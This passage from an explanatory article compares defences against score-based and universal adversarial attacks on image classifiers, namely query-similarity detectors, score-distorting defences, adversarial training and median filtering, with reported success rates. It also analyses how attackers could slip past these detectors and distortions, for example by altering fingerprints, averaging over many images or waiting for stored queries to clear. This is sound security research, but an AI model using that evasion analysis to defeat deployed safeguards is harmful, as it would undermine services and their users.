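The score-based attacks did much better than DUAttack with far fewer queries, but they searched for a different kind of pattern and had 80 times as many images. The Perlin pattern did as well as the score-based attacks without querying ResNet-50, but its L-infinity limit was 16 instead of the usual 10. This limit can matter more than the type of access. In Yu and colleagues' tests on VGG-19, raising it from 7 to 13 increased the success rate from 38.6% to 84.8%.

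The success measures also differ. DUAttack's figure covers only images the network had classified correctly, while the jigsaw figure is a fooling rate over all images. The two perturbations have similar L2 norms, so this comparison is more informative than most. On this network, a good substitute worked better than a million label queries.

No one seems to have published a comparison of the same search for universal perturbations run with scores and with labels. Comparing the two success rates after 10,000, 100,000 and a million queries would settle how much scores add over labels.

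## Which defences work against score-based attacks, per-image and universal?

A defender can disrupt the attacker's search or make the classifier itself harder to fool. The difference matters for universal perturbations because a defence that only disrupts the search does not stop a perturbation that the attacker has already found or has computed on a substitute model.

### Recognising near-copies

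An attacker working on one image usually sends the service hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of it, which ordinary users rarely do. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, built a detector that looks for such near-copies. It processes each query as follows:

1. Round every pixel value coarsely, in steps of 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 or 50 values along it, one position at a time.
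3. Turn the contents of each window into a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if the contents change. The calculation includes a secret value, so an attacker can't work out the hashes.
4. Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint, and flag the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any stored fingerprint.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and so 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values. If two queries differ in ten values after rounding, at most 200 windows change, and about 47 of the 50 hashes should still match.

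Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five per-image attacks, two of which use scores. On an ImageNet classifier, the targeted NES attack used a median of 10,213 queries without the defence. Blacklight first flagged it after three queries on average, and flagged 97.6% of its queries overall. It flagged 99.9% of the queries in Moon and colleagues' parsimonious attack. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, none of the five attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

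Opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker, because Blacklight compares queries from all accounts. The attacker could instead wait for the service to clear its stored fingerprints, which it might do once a day. At one useful query per day, the fastest of the five attacks would take about three years on a CIFAR-10 image.

### Looking for a trend in the scores

Near-copies can also be harmless, since a security camera, for example, may send almost the same picture all day. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed 50 attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera frames. In the ImageNet tests, Blacklight wrongly flagged an average of 42% of the harmless images. Retuning it removed these false alarms but cut the share of attack queries it caught from 91% to 54%.

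Their own detector adds a second check. During an attack, the score of the original class tends to drift downwards, so each score is related to the ones before it. The scores of camera frames should go up and down without such a pattern. The Ljung–Box test, a standard test for this kind of dependence, computes

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

for $n$ scores, where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ queries apart and $h$ is the largest gap considered. Suppose there are 15 scores and $h$ is 1. A correlation of 0.6 gives $Q=6.6$, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives $Q=0.7$, which would happen 39% of the time. The detector raises an alarm below 2.5%.

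In the same ImageNet tests, this detector caught nearly all attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless images. It raised no false alarms on CIFAR-10. A camera feed could still trigger false alarms if something harmless, such as fading daylight, makes the scores drift.

The second check is also slow because it needs at least 15 similar queries. On ImageNet, the detector took an average of 45 queries to identify an attack. Square Attack needed a median of only 11 queries on ResNet-50 in its original tests, so many attacks would finish before this detector could identify them. Blacklight can detect an attack as early as the second query.

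Lee and colleagues also showed that an attacker can alter images so that Blacklight's fingerprints no longer match, even though the images still look alike. They therefore add secret randomness to the rounding step of their own detector.

### What detectors would do to a universal search

Blacklight compares each query with all the stored ones, so it can still find near-copies when a universal search mixes many different images. In Koga and Takemoto's search on skin photographs, almost every query after the first 1,000 is a near-copy of an earlier one. If the service refused to answer these, the attacker would learn little beyond the scores of the clean images. Querying each image only once a day would make the search take 14 to 27 years.

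The following predictions come from how the two detectors work, not from experiments.

| Universal search | Queries per image | Blacklight | Detector with trend test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koga and Takemoto | 5,000 to 10,000 | Flags most queries after the first pass | Flags images once a trend appears |
| ZO-AdaMM | About 4,400 | Flags most queries after the first pass | Flags images once a trend appears |
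| Perlin patterns | About 100 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Two-query attack | 2 | Flags the second query if the step is small | Has too few queries |
| One-query attack | 1 | Finds no near-copies | Finds no near-copies |

It is hard to predict how the Perlin search would fare because two of its patterns can differ by the whole perturbation budget. The same photograph with two different patterns may then look quite different after rounding, so few hashes would match.

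The two-query attack may be easier to detect than you would expect from so few queries, because Blacklight needs only one pair of near-identical queries. However, an attacker whose second query is blocked can switch to the one-query attack, which did almost as well on ResNet-50.

*You Only Query Once* presents its attack as a way to avoid detectors that look for many similar queries. The reasoning is sound for detectors that compare whole images, since each photograph appears only once. But Li et al. and Lee et al. tested only per-image attacks, and as of December 2026 no one seems to have published a test of either detector on a universal search. A defender could also look for a perturbation that recurs across different photographs, but neither detector is designed to do this.

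### Random Logit Scaling

A service can also keep answering but return misleading scores. In Random Logit Scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues introduced in 2026, the service multiplies all the logits by a new random number $m$ for each query. This raises the ratio between any two scores to the power $m$:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\Big(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\Big)^m$$

Since $m$ is positive, the order of the classes stays the same, so the model loses no accuracy. Their standard range for $m$ is 0.5 to 10.

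In the earlier cat example, a small perturbation changed the logits from (4, 2, 1) to (3.5, 2.2, 1) and lowered the score for "cat" from 0.844 to 0.738. Suppose the service draws a logit multiplier of 0.5 for the clean photograph and 2 for the perturbed one. It then returns "cat" scores of 0.629 and 0.925, so the attacker rejects a change that helped.

On ResNet-50, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.6% and NES's from 99.3% to 57.8%, with up to 10,000 queries per image. With a range of 0.5 to 1,000, the rates fell to 48.5% for Square Attack and 56.9% for NES.

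The returned scores also become less reliable for ordinary users. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the standard range and to 4.5% with the wide one.

An attacker can reduce the randomness by sending the same image several times and averaging the scores. On the ResNet-18, averaging over ten queries raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% with the standard range, but only from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wide range. Repeated queries also make the attack easier for a similarity detector to spot.

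### Dashed Line Defense

Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues also published in 2026, needs no randomness. It replaces the true margin $L$ between the top two classes with a false one, calculated by a fixed rule. The rule divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. If an interval starts at $b$, the service returns one of two values:

$$L_{\text{high}}=b+h\tau+(1-h)(L-b)\qquad\qquad L_{\text{low}}=b+h\tau-h(L-b)$$

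In the experiments, $\tau$ was 6, $h$ was 0.3, and the rule switched between the two formulas every 0.12 units of margin. As the true margin falls, the high value falls too, but the low value rises.

Suppose an attacker's best image so far has a true margin of 4.0, which the service reports as 0.60. The service reports a true margin of 3.9 as 4.53 and 3.8 as 0.66, and it reports every smaller margin down to zero as more than 0.60. The attacker therefore rejects every improvement unless a single step is large enough to change the label.

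With at most 2,500 queries per image, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 98.4% to 27.7% on a WideResNet-50 and from 84.9% to 9.0% on MaxViT-T, which uses transformer layers. Fu and colleagues then let the attacker sometimes accept an image that seemed less effective, a common way to escape a dead end in a search. This raised the success rate to 39.1% on the WideResNet-50 and 18.6% on MaxViT-T.

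They also tested AAA, an earlier defence that bends the reported margin into a wave. On another network, Square Attack's success rate against AAA rose from 38.3% to 58.5% when the attacker reversed direction after getting stuck. A defence can therefore look much stronger than it is if researchers test it only against attackers who don't know about it.

Dashed Line Defense leaves the labels unchanged and adds almost no computing time, but it can distort confidence severely. With two classes, a logit margin of 4.0 corresponds to a score of 0.98, while the reported margin of 0.60 corresponds to only 0.65.

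### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues use the defender's access to the model to choose misleading scores for each image. Their Gradient Confusion Defense looks for returned scores $\tilde p$ that solve

$$\min_{\tilde p}\;\langle\nabla f,\nabla\tilde f\rangle\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert p-\tilde p\rVert_1\le\xi$$

where $f$ is the true margin and $\tilde f$ is the margin that the attacker sees. The defence tries to make the gradient the attacker can estimate point away from the true one, while limiting the total change in the scores to $\xi$. An exact solution would be circular, since the best scores depend on a gradient that itself depends on the scores, so the method uses an approximation.

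Javeri and colleagues proved that, for very small steps, the probability that a random search makes the wrong decision is at least the angle between the two gradients divided by 180 degrees. An angle of 50 degrees, for example, gives a wrong decision at least 28% of the time. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees. These averages are all below 90 degrees, so the defence hides part of the true direction but usually doesn't reverse it.

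The next table compares the attacks' success rates against it and against Random Logit Scaling, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with at most 1,000 queries per image.

| Attack | No defence | Random Logit Scaling | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 99.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| SignHunter, L-infinity | 99.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandits, L-infinity | 98.0% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
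| Bandits, L2 | 82.7% | 4.2% | 0.9% |

On ViT-B/16, Gradient Confusion reduced Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA reduced it further, to 26.7%. Two adaptive versions of Square Attack did worse against Gradient Confusion than the ordinary version, succeeding on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, so these tests give little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapted successfully.

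The defence preserves the top label but makes each prediction take about 15% longer. It also changes the scores more than competing defences do. On ImageNet, the total change across all classes averages 0.58 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling.

### Can averaging over many images undo the distortion?

None of the three papers that introduced these defences tested them against a universal attack. Universal attacks differ from per-image ones because the search already averages scores over many images.

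This should help against Random Logit Scaling, which draws a new random number for every query. If the randomness gives each score a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two trial perturbations, averaged over $n$ images, has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $s=0.1$, the error is 0.14 for one image and 0.0045 for 1,000 images. An attacker could therefore detect an improvement of 0.01 in the average score using 1,000 images but not using one, without sending any image twice with the same perturbation.

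However, Koga and Takemoto's search takes much smaller steps. If it lowers the average score from 0.9 to 0.3 over 5,000 iterations, the average gain per iteration is 0.00012, about 1/37 of the noise. The attacker would also sometimes keep a bad perturbation because random noise made its score look better, and then reject better ones. A gradient-based search such as ZO-AdaMM would probably cope better, because its errors average out over many steps.

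Drawing the random numbers from a wider range makes averaging even harder. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits falls from 2 to 1. With the standard range, the average returned score for the leading class falls from 0.984 to 0.950. With a range of 0.5 to 1,000, it falls only from 0.99984 to 0.99953, because most of the random numbers push the score close to 1.

An attacker can't average out a fixed distortion by repeating a query, because the same misleading score comes back each time. Averaging over more images doesn't help either if the distortion misleads the attacker in the same way on all of them, because the average still converges to the wrong value.

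But a fixed rule can affect different images differently. In Dashed Line Defense, adding $\tau$ to the true margin always adds $\tau$ to the reported one. If the images' margins were spread evenly across the intervals, the distortions would cancel, and the average reported margin would change by the same amount as the true average. Even with about 10,000 images, though, the noise would be as large as a true improvement of 0.01 on every image. Real margins also aren't spread evenly, so some of the distortion would probably remain.

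With Gradient Confusion, averaging the estimated gradients across images should weaken their errors if those errors point in unrelated directions on different images. Errors that share a direction will add up, as the useful parts of the gradients do. Javeri and colleagues measured the errors for one image at a time, so their results don't show which happens.

### Rounding and hiding scores

Rounding is a simpler fixed distortion. Suppose a service rounds scores to two decimal places and a perturbation lowers every score by 0.0001. An attacker with one image will usually see no change. With 1,000 images, about 1% of the scores will cross a rounding boundary, so about ten of them will drop by 0.01. The rounded scores then fall by about 0.1 in total, the same as the unrounded scores. Rounding therefore protects less against a universal search than against a per-image one, except on images whose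 scores are so close to 0 or 1 that they never reach a boundary.

A service can also withhold its scores. This makes a universal search harder but not impossible, because attackers can still count how many labels change, as Yu and colleagues did. The same is true of the three score-changing defences, because they all preserve the predicted label.

Hiding or distorting scores also deprives honest users of information. Dashtbani and colleagues mention medical systems, where doctors may want to rely only on confident predictions, and systems that use a small gap between the top two scores to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A clinic that refers uncertain cases to a specialist couldn't identify them from labels alone, and might refer the wrong ones if the scores were distorted.

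### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, so it can also protect against perturbations that the attacker has already finished or computed elsewhere. For any perturbation budget,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i+\delta)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(x_i+\delta_i)$$

The left side is the damage from the best universal perturbation, and the right side is the damage when the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation therefore cannot fool a classifier on more images than the best per-image attacks with the same budget.

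On the robust CIFAR-10 model that Krone and colleagues attacked, for example, per-image attacks succeeded on 18 of 100 images. A universal perturbation within the same budget would fool the model on at most 18 of them, unless the per-image attacks missed adversarial examples for some of the other images.

A defender worried only about universal perturbations could train against the left side of the inequality. The training would alternate between adjusting one shared perturbation to raise the average loss and adjusting the network to lower it. This is a weaker requirement than resisting a separate perturbation for every image, but it gives less protection against per-image attacks. The defender would have to keep updating the perturbation, because many different universal perturbations can work against the same network.

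Protection within one budget also doesn't guarantee protection outside it, or against patterns that the training didn't cover. Co and colleagues tested an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples from other models. For 53.6% of images, at least one of 1,000 Perlin patterns pushed the correct class out of the network's top five, compared with 66.4% for the ordinary version, so the training helped only modestly.

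### Filtering the image

Co and colleagues also tried to remove the perturbation before classification. They retrained Inception-v3 with a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it.

In a row of pixels with the values 100, 100, 116, 100 and 100, a filter that processes three values at a time replaces 116 with 100 and removes the disturbance. But if a perturbation produces wider bands, such as 116, 116, 116, 84, 84 and 84, the same filter leaves the row unchanged. Perlin and Gabor patterns swing between the highest and lowest values allowed, which Co and colleagues suggest may help them survive the filter.

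Across L-infinity budgets from 4 to 16, the filter reduced the mean and median error rates by 13.2 to 16.9 percentage points for Perlin noise and by 7.2 to 10.8 points for Gabor noise. Without the filter, the median Perlin pattern caused a 57.7% error rate at a budget of 16, so the filtered model would still misclassify more than 40% of images.

These tests used random patterns, not ones chosen to fool the filtered model. An attacker who queries that model gets scores that already reflect the filter's effect, so the search would favour patterns that still work after filtering.
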